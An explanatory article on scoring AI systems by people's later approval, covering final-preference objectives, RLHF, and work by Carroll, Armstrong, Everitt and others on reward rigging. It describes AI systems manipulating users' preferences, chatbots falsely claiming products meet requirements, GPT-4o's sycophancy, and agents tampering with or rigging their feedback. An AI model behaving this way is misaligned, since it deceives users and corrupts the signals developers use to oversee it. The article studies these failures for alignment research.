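# Judging AI systems by people's later approval: final preferences, hindsight feedback and after-the-fact endorsement

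## Judging an AI by what the person says afterwards

After-the-fact evaluation scores an AI system by what a person prefers, reports or does after interacting with it. Examples include the thumbs-up button at the end of a chat and the survey that a video platform sends its users some weeks later. The practice rests on the reasonable idea that people judge an experience better once they have had it, but by then the system may have changed what they want.

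Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than repeatedly urging her to keep to good habits. So it disregards her original request, soothes her and supports her in routinely eating badly. Alice ends up content, and Carroll and colleagues stipulate that her satisfaction is genuine.

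"Final Alice" endorses what the assistant did, but "Initial Alice" might find the outcome horrifying and call the soothing manipulation, and it is unclear which of them should score the assistant. It is also unclear from the story whether Alice has come to believe that the food does her less harm than she feared, or believes what she always did and cares less about it.

Letting initial Alice decide also has a problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a second character, Charlie. He uses a therapy chatbot that learned his preferences at the start and keeps using them. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later. This failure gives designers some reason to ask people later rather than at the start.

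An ex post objective scores an AI system's behaviour by what the person judges or does after the interaction. There are five main kinds. The final-preference objective scores the whole interaction, including its first step, by the preferences the person has at the end, and Alice's assistant does very well on it. Hindsight feedback is a rating that the evaluator (whoever gives the judgment) makes after seeing real or simulated consequences. End-of-interaction ratings, also called immediate feedback, come when the interaction stops, before anyone knows its consequences. Later surveys collect users' opinions after some time has passed. Retention is the share of users who return to a product after a given time, so it measures an action rather than an opinion.

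### Why designers prefer a late judgment

The plainest reason to ask people afterwards is that they can then see the consequences. A person who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings that a simulated customer, itself a language model, gave straight after the conversation. As training went on, the satisfaction ratings rose while the customer's true utility fell. They scored a purchase that missed the customer's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as a positive number that shrank the more the customer overpaid. Average utility eventually dropped below zero, so the customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one exchange, the chatbot claimed that two products met the customer's demand for 8K resolution,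 when neither did. A customer would not know this when the chat ended, but would find out after unpacking the product. Because the customers were simulated, the experiment shows that this can happen but is a poor guide to how often real shoppers are misled.

Real users sometimes regret what they did on an AI's advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found users who had sent personal messages it drafted, then returned to express regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, those that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The data don't show whether the regretful users had also given a thumbs-up, but a designer who saw only the ratings would not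 have known about the regret.

A second advantage of asking people later is that passing moods have time to fade. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. People also plan to wait for a later reward, then take the immediate one when the time comes. If Alice asks for fast food late at night, she may only be hungry, so it seems sensible to ask her again in the morning. But her answer in the morning may also reflect a passing state. Carroll and colleagues mention a person who doesn't want the assistant to serve breakfast because they have just eaten it, and they doubt that this counts as a changed preference. A designer who wants to filter out such temporary states would have to ask more than once.

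People often have no settled view of something they have never lived with, so asking them beforehand collects guesses. Kanwal and Tran draw on a long line of psychology and philosophy in which people find out what they want by acting, and revise their goals as results come in. On this view, people judging afterwards have preferences that were only starting to form beforehand. But the same review reports that after making a choice, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most of all when their first preferences were weak or uncertain. These are the people for whom waiting looked most useful. Some of the shift is honest learning and some of it seems to be the wish to have chosen well, and a favourable answer given afterwards does not show which.

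### How the later judge can differ from the earlier one

Final Alice can differ from initial Alice in more than the information she has. A judgment made afterwards can also differ from one made before because of the person's memory of the episode, the standards she applies, and who is still there to answer.

On questions of fact, the person judging later usually has the advantage, like the customer who has unpacked the product. But Sharma and colleagues also found users who adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had validated and then acted on them. As long as such a user holds the belief, he will rate the chatbot as if what it told him were fact.

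Someone who rates a conversation as it ends remembers it clearly, while someone who answers a survey a month later remembers only part of it. Designers easily overlook this difference because the same person is answering and sounds just as sure. How a question is asked also affects the answer. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or name a price, and that they favour a medical treatment more when they hear the survival rate than when they hear the death rate, though the odds are identical. A faded memory presumably makes people more susceptible to these effects.

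Most people who find Alice's case disturbing are thinking about standards, but standards also drift without any influence from AI. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed laypeople through hypothetical decisions about allocating kidneys and found that their preferences shifted within days. The choices did not reveal why, and the paper suggests that finding out would require richer material, such as the participants' own explanations of their decisions. So if a person judges differently in June than in May, the AI system she used in between may have had nothing to do with it. To find out, an evaluator needs some idea of how she would have judged without it.

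Facts and standards are also hard to separate in practice. When a developer infers what a person wants from her feedback, the result reflects her beliefs, moods and biases as well as her values. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the term "cognitive state", meaning everything in the person that affects her evaluation, rather than speaking of preferences alone. "The evaluator's state" is a convenient name for the same thing, and using it doesn't require knowing which part of Alice has changed.

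Later approval can be measured only among the people who respond. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users submitted with feedback, the share with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not exclude the possibility that a different mix of people had begun to send feedback, which could produce the trend even if no individual user had changed. The problem is worse for a survey sent after six months, because it misses the people who left in the second week. If Alice's diet makes her ill enough, she won't be able to give a bad rating at all.

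### Some terms from machine learning

So far "trained to maximize her satisfaction" has stood in for something more exact. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. A reward function attaches a number to each such step. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each state, and the time horizon is the number of steps that count. Optimization, in this setting, means searching for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

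E_π [ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ],

where s stands for states, a for actions, R for the reward function and H for the horizon.

In Alice's case, the state includes what she has eaten and what she has said, and an action might be a reply or a food order. Her reactions are part of how one state leads to the next. If the reward depends on her satisfaction, her worries are part of the environment that the system's actions can alter, and nothing in the model rules out altering them. The horizon affects which changes the system can plan for. A system that looks only one reply ahead has no reason to choose reassurance that takes twenty conversations to work, but it may choose flattery that works within a single reply. The standard model also has only one reward function, fixed from the start, so it cannot represent the question of whether to score outcomes by Alice's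 preferences before or after they change.

Developers of language models can rarely write down the reward function, so they estimate it from people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people commonly compare or rate the model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict these judgments, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher under the preference model. Training now also uses synthetic data made from written specifications of good behaviour, but Sharma and colleagues describe human feedback as still central. RLHF is already partly after the fact, since the rater reads a whole response before judging it and may have been persuaded by it while reading. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF can therefore be interpreted as an approximation to the final-preference objective, although they grant that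 this interpretation depends on what counts as a step.

### Evidence and target

A person's later judgment can be used as evidence about an AI or as a target for training it. Suppose that Alice's assistant was not trained on her later judgments, and that a researcher asks her after a year whether it did her good. Her "yes" is evidence. The researcher can compare it with her medical results and her original instructions, and can give it less weight if the transcripts are full of soothing. Now suppose that the developers use the same answer as the reward. Every way of getting a "yes" then counts the same, whether Alice becomes healthier or comes to value health less, and optimization will favour whichever is easier. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once somebody optimizes for it.

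In April 2025 OpenAI used ratings from users both as evidence of how good a model was and as a target for training it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tries out a new version on a small group of users before release and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers side by side, and their patterns of use. For an update of its GPT-4o model, it also fed thumbs-up and thumbs-down data into training as an additional reward signal. Some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. The model turned out to flatter people, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

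Thumbs-up ratings from trial users could not have given much warning here, because training had already pushed the model towards whatever earns them. But the episode doesn't show that the thumbs data alone caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. If that was the problem, later feedback seems like the solution. By August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wanted to measure long-term usefulness and not just whether users had liked an answer in the moment. It also said it paid attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign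 that the product is useful.

OpenAI presents return visits there as a figure it monitors, and so as evidence. They are weak evidence in a case like Alice's, because a contented Alice would return every day. Monitoring a figure is also less distinct from aiming at it than it looks. A company that never trains on return visits, but keeps whichever version of its product scores better on them, is still selecting for return visits, only more slowly and from fewer candidates.

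## Scoring by the person's final preferences, and why it rewards changing them

Alice's assistant does so well on the final-preference objective because its actions determine the preferences used to score it. To represent this, Carroll and colleagues extended the standard Markov decision process to what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which the person's preferences can change along with the rest of the world.

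### A decision process with changing standards

Like the standard model, the extended one has states s and actions a, but it adds the evaluator's state, θ. A single transition rule gives the probability of each possible next pair of s and θ, given their current values and the system's action. One reply can therefore order Alice a burger and also make her worry less about eating it.

There is a separate reward function, R_θ, for each state θ the evaluator might be in. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the number a person in state θ would give a step, even if she is in a different state when the step happens. Final Alice can score the first day's advice, and initial Alice can score a future in which she no longer cares about her health. Carroll and colleagues take these numbers to be whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if a developer ran it on the person while she was in state θ.

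The final-preference objective asks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π [ Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed over t = 0, …, H − 1,

where θ_H is the evaluator's state after the last step. Scoring by initial preferences puts θ₀ in its place, so that the person as she was at the start judges every step. Scoring by momentary preferences uses θ_t, so that she judges each step as she is when it begins, which is roughly what happens when a recommender system learns to maximize total clicks.

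A developer could treat Alice's state as one more fact about the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues argue that the developer would still have to decide whether the reward for the first day's advice should depend on Alice's state that day or at the end.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can do only two things at each step. It can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. Unaffected Bob gives 10 points to a step in which the system does nothing and −100 to a step in which it influences him. He applies these scores even to a future in which he has become a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. Influenced Bob gives −100 to inaction and 100 to influence.

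The last action determines Bob's final preferences, which are the ones used to judge the system. Over three steps, the system can choose among eight sequences of actions. In the table, N means the system does nothing and I means it influences Bob, who starts out unaffected.

| Actions | Bob at the end | Score by final preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by momentary preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
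| N N N | unaffected | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| N N I | influenced | −100 | −80 | −80 |
| N I N | unaffected | −80 | −80 | −190 |
| N I I | influenced | 100 | −190 | 10 |
| I N N | unaffected | −80 | −80 | −190 |
| I N I | influenced | 100 | −190 | −300 |
| I I N | unaffected | −190 | −190 | −100 |
| I I I | influenced | 300 | −300 | 100 |

When Bob's final preferences determine the score, the system does best by influencing him at every step, which scores 300 points, compared with 30 for never influencing him. An uninfluenced Bob would give constant influence −300, his lowest score for any sequence. Converting him only at the last step scores −100, because the converted Bob objects to the two steps without conspiracy theories. Converting him for two steps and then stopping scores −190, because his original preferences return and he objects to what happened in the meantime.

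Momentary scoring also favours constant influence here, but unaffected Bob's −100 for the first step stays in the total, and influence needs three steps to come out ahead. The final-preference objective leaves out that −100 because Bob no longer holds that opinion when the scoring takes place.

A common proposal is to shorten the system's horizon so that changing someone now for the sake of later reward is no longer worthwhile. With only one step, momentary scoring gives −100 for influencing Bob and 10 for doing nothing, so the system leaves him alone. Final-preference scoring gives 100 for influencing him and 10 for doing nothing. The system is rewarded for changing Bob's preferences in the same step that it changes them, so shortening the horizon can't remove the incentive.

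The system doesn't always score best by leaving the person as changed as possible. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. The optimal policy under final preferences is to push him into poetry at every step except the last. Presumably, stopping then brings back his longing to be a poet, so he approves of all the time he spent unhappily being one.

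### Separating better results from a changed standard

The 270-point difference between constant influence and constant inaction combines two changes, one in how the system acts and one in which Bob judges it. Carroll and colleagues don't separate the two, but their effects can be calculated from the reported scores. By unaffected Bob's standard, switching from inaction to influence lowers the score by 330, from 30 to −300. Having influenced Bob judge that same influence raises it by 600, from −300 to 300, for a net gain of 270.

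The −330 is the outcome term, which measures how much better or worse the results are by an unchanged standard. The 600 is the evaluator term, which measures what the change of standard adds. For the general formula, let U_θ(ξ) be the total score that a person in state θ gives to a history ξ, meaning everything that happened from start to finish. Suppose that the system's policy produces the history ξ¹ and leaves the person in state θ¹, while inaction would have produced ξ⁰ and θ⁰. Then

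U_θ¹(ξ¹) − U_θ⁰(ξ⁰) = [ U_θ⁰(ξ¹) − U_θ⁰(ξ⁰) ] + [ U_θ¹(ξ¹) − U_θ⁰(ξ¹) ].

The first bracket is the outcome term and the second is the evaluator term. When chance plays a part, each term becomes an average over many runs. A developer who trains on final scores rewards only the total on the left, so a point from the evaluator term raises the reward as much as a point from the outcome term.

The evaluator term measures how much of the approval depends on the person having changed, so a large term isn't proof of manipulation. A student who comes to love difficult music will rate her lessons more highly than she would have before taking them, and the evaluator term may account for the whole difference. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers as in Bob's case for an example about an AI personal trainer, where the change looks more welcome.

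The split also depends on whose standard is the base. If it is influenced Bob's, the outcome term becomes 600, because he sees the move from inaction to influence as a great improvement, and the evaluator term becomes −330. The total is still 270. Using unaffected Bob's standard means asking what he would have thought if the system had left him alone. His standard at least doesn't come from the system under evaluation, but he can be wrong too, as the therapy chatbot's user was when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought.

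Appealing to what Bob truly wants probably doesn't avoid the choice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) counts it as a failure of alignment when a system earns reward for actions that go against users' true preferences. But Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single set of true preferences across all her states, and doubt even more that developers could find it. People give biased feedback, and correcting the bias would require a model of human error that nobody has. Developers could instead ask people when they are fully informed and thinking clearly, but nobody is ever quite in that state.

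### How strongly each Bob feels

Adding up these scores assumes that a point from influenced Bob means the same as a point from unaffected Bob. Suppose a developer divides influenced Bob's numbers by 20, so that he gives 5 to influence and −5 to inaction. He still wants the same thing, but constant influence now earns 15 points and constant inaction earns 30, so the final-preference objective favours leaving him alone. The two policies tie when his numbers are a tenth of their original size. Influenced Bob would make the same choices on any of these scales, so the developer can't find the right one by watching him choose.

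Carroll and colleagues chose numbers that someone might plausibly give if asked to put a value on each possible step. They acknowledge that comparing intensity across versions of a person and adding up points over time are both contested assumptions. They raise this when discussing momentary scoring, but it applies equally to final preferences whenever two policies would leave the person judging by different preferences.

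How strongly unaffected Bob objects to influence hardly matters under the final-preference objective. If he rated influence at −1,000,000 instead of −100, constant influence would still score 300. Under momentary scoring, a strong objection can protect him. If he rated influence at −1,000, constant influence over three steps would score −800. Carroll and colleagues consider whether Bob might exaggerate for this reason, and point out that influenced Bob could exaggerate in return, so the numbers would grow without limit. Under final preferences, unaffected Bob gains nothing by exaggerating how much he would hate the conversion. To prevent it, he would have to claim that he enjoys inaction more than influenced Bob enjoys conspiracy theories.

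### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction baseline, a policy that takes no action at any step. They call the way the person's state would develop under that policy "natural reward evolution". A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the possible sequences of states θ₀, θ₁, … from what they are under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if and only if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

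The baseline accounts for the ways people change without AI, as the laypeople in *Moral Change or Noise?* did within days. A system that prevents such change therefore influences the person, even though she stays the same, while a system that leaves it alone does not.

The definition looks only at effects, so it doesn't require a system to intend to influence anyone. Carroll and colleagues point out that even an objective that rewards a system for acting at random could create an incentive for influence, if random actions happened to change people. The definition also doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation, so anyone who wants to condemn an instance of influence needs a further argument.

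Defining inaction is harder. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because they expect a recommender based on upvotes would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. For a chatbot, inaction could mean silence, a bare factual answer or whatever the user would have found with a search engine. Each would give a different measure of how much the chatbot had changed her.

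In Bob's case, the only optimal policy under final preferences is to influence him constantly. Carroll and colleagues write that the final-preference objective is likely to give even more of a "carte blanche" for influence than momentary scoring, because the person's earlier evaluations don't count at all. Of the eight objectives they compare, they consider this one the most susceptible to incentives for influence. This has some practical importance because, on one reading, ordinary RLHF comes close to using the final-preference objective.

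### A robot in the kitchen

A less artificial example uses a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. A robot and a human earn 25 points for each soup they complete. The human also has a favourite job, described here by a number θ between 0 and 1. The human gains θ points for each onion that goes into a pot and 1 − θ points for each plate of soup that reaches the counter. A soup takes three onions and one plate, so it is worth 25 + 3θ + (1 − θ) = 26 + 2θ. This is 26 points for someone who cares only about plates (θ = 0) and 28 for someone who cares only about onions (θ = 1).

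Doing a job makes the human like it more. Each onion the human delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. If the human starts at θ = 0, scoring by final preferences gives the robot an incentive to block the plates until the human gives up and starts carrying onions. The score includes no penalty for blocking. After three onions θ is 7/8, and if the game ended there, the human would value every soup at 27.75 points, including any made before the change.

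Scoring by initial preferences gives the robot the opposite incentive. The robot would keep a human who likes plates away from the onions, even when carrying an onion would help, in case the human came to enjoy carrying onions.

Carroll and colleagues worked this out on paper, without human players, and assumed that cooking speed doesn't matter. Their result depends heavily on that assumption. If blocking made the pair produce just one fewer soup, the robot would come out ahead only in a game that would otherwise have produced more than fourteen, even if the human ended up caring about nothing but onions. The reward lost in producing a small evaluator term can easily outweigh it. Bob has no such protection, because the same action changes him and earns the points.

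### What has to be true for this to happen

Bob's example shows that the final-preference objective can reward influence. For this to happen with real people, a system must be able to change their state, it must encounter the actions that do so during training, and people must give higher scores in the changed state.

There is good evidence that AI can change what people believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. When told to argue for the theory, this model raised belief by an average of 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, from about 55. The standard GPT-4o raised it by 11.9 points. A newer model,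 GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for the theories, so how much a system can change people's beliefs depends partly on the model.

These participants began undecided, whereas Bob began firmly opposed. Their new beliefs were also easy to undo. After a second conversation in which a model corrected the false claims, participants in the first experiment believed the theory less than they had at the start. Scoring by final preferences would therefore have given different results before and after the correction.

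Deeper preferences are presumably harder to change. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a person's sense of identity to abstract values, which they describe as relatively persistent. But a system can raise its score without changing the deepest layer, as Alice's assistant did just by soothing a worry.

The experiment doesn't show that training would find such changes, because the researchers told the model what to argue for. The simulated shoppers offer some evidence that it might, since chatbots trained on their ratings learned to mislead them without being told to. Those chatbots changed a belief about a product, which is still part of the evaluator's state. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system doesn't need to observe or represent the person's state to benefit from changing it, because the reward signal is enough to favour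 whatever works on average. But they also expect the final-preference objective to be among the hardest of their eight to optimize, and they consider it an open question whether current recommender systems learn to exert harmful long-term influence. A developer who optimizes the objective badly may see little of the predicted behaviour.

For this scoring to reward changing someone's preferences, the changed person must also be easier to please, and this isn't always so. In the clickbait example, users who have seen too much of it become disillusioned and give lower scores, so scoring by final preferences favours ordinary news, while scoring by initial preferences favours clickbait. In another example, a man drinks too little water, and the system can get him to drink more only by making him anxious about dehydration. He would give a lower score once anxious, so a system scored by his final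 preferences leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues judged the optimal behaviour under final preferences acceptable in these two examples, undesirable in the cases of Bob and the poet, and hard to assess in the case of the personal trainer. They built the examples to expose the weaknesses of different objectives, so the count doesn't show how often each result would occur in practice.

In the study by Costello and colleagues, participants whom the AI misled rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, against 3.84 among participants whom it had argued out of the theory. The misled participants' trust in AI also rose more. This comparison does not show Bob's evaluator term, because the study had no group that the AI left alone. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misled participants may have found the AI more collaborative because it supported something they already half believed.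 If that also explains the ratings of its arguments, the AI could have received them without changing anyone's standard.

### When final preferences are harmless

If the system cannot affect how the person develops, every policy is scored by the same final preferences, so the objective does not reward influencing them. Scoring by final preferences then has all the advantages of a late judgment.

Even if every reachable version of the person ranks the policies the same way, the final-preference objective can choose a policy that none of them ranks first. Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows this. An unaffected person gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence, and an influenced person gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence, so both prefer inaction. With a single step, however, influence earns 20 points because the influenced person scores it, while inaction earns only 5.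 Carroll and colleagues use this example against momentary scoring, but it is also an objection to scoring by final preferences. Over three steps, the best policy by final preferences is to do nothing twice and then influence the person at the last step, which earns 70 points, against 15 for leaving her alone throughout.

So the changed states must also not raise her scores overall. A developer could try to ensure this by measuring how far each policy's score falls below the highest score the same judge would give any policy. In this example, inaction then has a shortfall of 0 and influence at the last moment has a shortfall of 5, so the system leaves the person alone.

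In Bob's case, this correction only produces a tie between constant inaction and constant influence. Inaction is the best possible policy by unaffected Bob's preferences, and influence is the best possible by influenced Bob's, so both have a shortfall of 0. A rule that let the system act only if every version of Bob preferred that to inaction would break the tie in favor of inaction, but the final-preference objective doesn't include one.

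## AI systems that learn their goal from feedback they can steer

Bob's system didn't have to learn what he wanted, because its scoring rule already assigned a score to every version of him. Most systems that serve people have to learn the goal from answers, ratings or instructions, and then act on it. If such a system is scored by the goal it has settled on by the end, some goals can earn it a higher score than others.

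Suppose a person wants either A or B. The system can achieve A well enough to earn 10 points, but B only well enough to earn 4. A neutral question gets the answer A half the time, so the system can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points. A leading question gets the answer A nine times in ten, which gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The system would therefore give up as much as 2.4 points to ask the leading question.

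People do worse under the leading question when outcomes are judged by their answers to the neutral one. If achieving A is worth nothing to someone who wants B, and the leading question never moves anyone from A to B, the average is 5.4 points. Half of the people want A and get it, one in ten still say they want B and get it, and the other four in ten wanted B but get A. The gain of 2.4 splits, as in Bob's case, into an outcome term of −1.6 and an evaluator term of 4. The system gets the same reward whether the question changed people's minds or only their answers.

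Rigging means steering a learning process so that it concludes in favour of a goal that is easier to achieve.

### Cake or Death

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote about this problem in a series of blog posts named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. In *Cake, or death!*, an agent assigns equal probability to two goals, producing cakes and producing deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which goal is right.

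In the naive version, the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which are divided between cake and death. If it asks, it will end up either making one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or causing three deaths, which it now values at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and get 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

The obvious correction is to score each outcome by the values the agent will hold in that outcome. Asking the programmer is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the agent asks. But if the agent has already worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. The agent then avoids the question, because it is designed to count an answer only once somebody has given it. A comment under a later post compares this to a child who knows his mother would forbid him a cookie and takes it without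 asking.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, proposed a rule called "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to a goal afterwards must equal the probability it assigns to that goal now. An answer may still make the agent certain, as long as the agent can't predict in which direction. The leading question breaks this rule because it raises the expected probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9.

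The rule was too weak for statements that mix values with facts. In *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death*, the agent can attempt one cake or one death. One task is easy and always succeeds, the other succeeds one time in ten, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Somebody it trusts then says that the right task is the hard one. The agent still gives cake and death a probability of one half each of being right, so it has followed the rule. But its expected score falls from 0.275 to at most 0.1, and it would have done better to silence the speaker. Armstrong therefore strengthened the rule so that it must hold conditional on any fact, such as cake being the hard task.

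An agent that learns by asking has many ways to break these rules. Armstrong mentions asking people when they are tired, using ambiguous words, choosing hypothetical cases that draw out the desired reaction, and bribing or threatening the respondent. The agent can also choose whom to ask. In *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility*, a hundred people would answer "cake" and one would answer "death". Since deaths are easier to produce than cakes, the agent does best by finding and asking the person who would answer "death".

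### Fanatics and yes-men

A system that can change people's values can gain more than a favourable answer by changing them. It could turn someone into an engineered fanatic, who wants exactly what the system finds easiest to provide, or a yes-man, who agrees to anything the system suggests.

Developers might be able to detect fanatics by rescaling the goals and checking whether people's predicted final values change. If they tripled the points for B, B would be worth 12 and A still 10, so a system that had been producing fanatics for A would switch to producing fanatics for B. People who had only answered a neutral question would want the same things as before. But this test would miss a yes-man, because he is useful to the system on almost any scale.

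Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple game in which an agent can bring rocks and diamonds to a goal area, and its user likes or dislikes each kind. The agent can consult an expert, who reports the user's tastes correctly, or a "fool", who is happy with everything. If the agent treats all feedback as accurate, it will usually get more reward by consulting the fool and collecting both. Everitt and Hutter call this feedback tampering. Their other examples include a suggestive question from a robot that can collect rocks more easily than diamonds, and a drug that leaves people happy and likely to approve of anything.

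### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave the problem a general mathematical form. A complete history h is the full sequence of the system's actions and observations, and a reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. A learning process ρ maps each complete history to a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The value of a policy π is then

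V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h),

where ξ stands for the system's initial beliefs about its environment. The history appears twice after the second sum. A policy can raise its value by leading to histories that score well under a given goal, or by leading to histories after which the process favours a more generous goal.

A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

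Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R,

is the same for every policy π, starting from any partial history h_m. Here the sum averages the reward functions themselves and not the scores they give.

A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on the environment, and the history merely provides evidence about which environment the system is in. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each environment μ a distribution over reward functions, such that

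P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer. Banking earns 10 points and medicine earns 1. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If she knows that her parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, asking either of them only reveals their shared answer, so the process is uninfluenceable.

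Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. Asking either parent leads to banking half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the child can still influence it, because when her parents disagree, her goal depends on whom she asks, although she can't tell in advance which choice would lead to banking.

### How the two properties are related

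Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. As with conservation of expected ethics, this is because a system that updates its beliefs correctly cannot expect its own actions to push those beliefs in a particular direction. If the goal depends only on facts about the environment, the system's actions can't shift the expected goal either.

The converse holds only in a looser sense. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that has the same expected reward function after every complete history, and so gives every policy the same value. But constructing it may require a larger set of possible environments. The proof treats each environment as a full list of the responses to everything the system might do, including questions it never asks. It assigns each list the goal expected at the outset plus the shift that each response on the list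 would cause. Because the original process is unriggable, the shifts from any one question average to zero. The shifts from responses the system hasn't heard therefore cancel out, and adding the shifts from those it has heard to the initial goal gives the goal that the original process would learn.

The goals constructed this way can be strange. For the child with independent parents, the environment where both say "banker" gets one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's, and the environments where they disagree get half of each. Nobody in the family holds these goals. But when her mother says "banker", the child can't tell whether her father agrees, and the two possible reward functions average to exactly the banker's.

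An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The converse theorem implies that some uninfluenceable process would reward the switch just as much. An uninfluenceable process can therefore fail too if the designers choose the wrong facts to determine the goal.

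A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse under every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother, who says "banker", takes one point off the child's score whichever goal the child adopts. The child still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get by asking her father. Yet by either goal, asking her father would have scored one point more. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does so.

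They also prove that any riggable process would lead the system to choose an action that scores lower on every goal it might learn, if the process's reward functions were suitably relabelled. The proof takes two actions that lead to different expected goals, and relabels the goals so that each gives one point less after the first action than after the second. The goal learned from the first action gives 1 point after the first action and 2 after the second, while the goal learned from the second gives −1 and 0. The system earns 1 point by taking the first action and 0 by taking the second, so it chooses the first, even though every goal it might learn gives more points for the second.

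### What the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues' repair works for any learning process. The designers choose a set policy in advance, and the goal becomes whatever the process would have learned if the system had followed it. In symbols, with π₀ as the set policy,

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

They explain the idea with an envelope. A system can't change its goal if the goal is whatever somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, but it can write the goal itself if the goal is whatever the envelope contains an hour from now. If the goal is instead what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the system on, forging a note is useless, because a forged note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. Armstrong and colleagues point to earlier versions of the repair, including one in Everitt's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General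 Intelligence*.

In the example of A and B, suppose the set policy is to ask the neutral question. The leading question is worth 5.4 points to the system, and the neutral question is worth 7 points. The system would now give up as much as 1.6 points to ask the neutral question, because the answer is better evidence of its goal.

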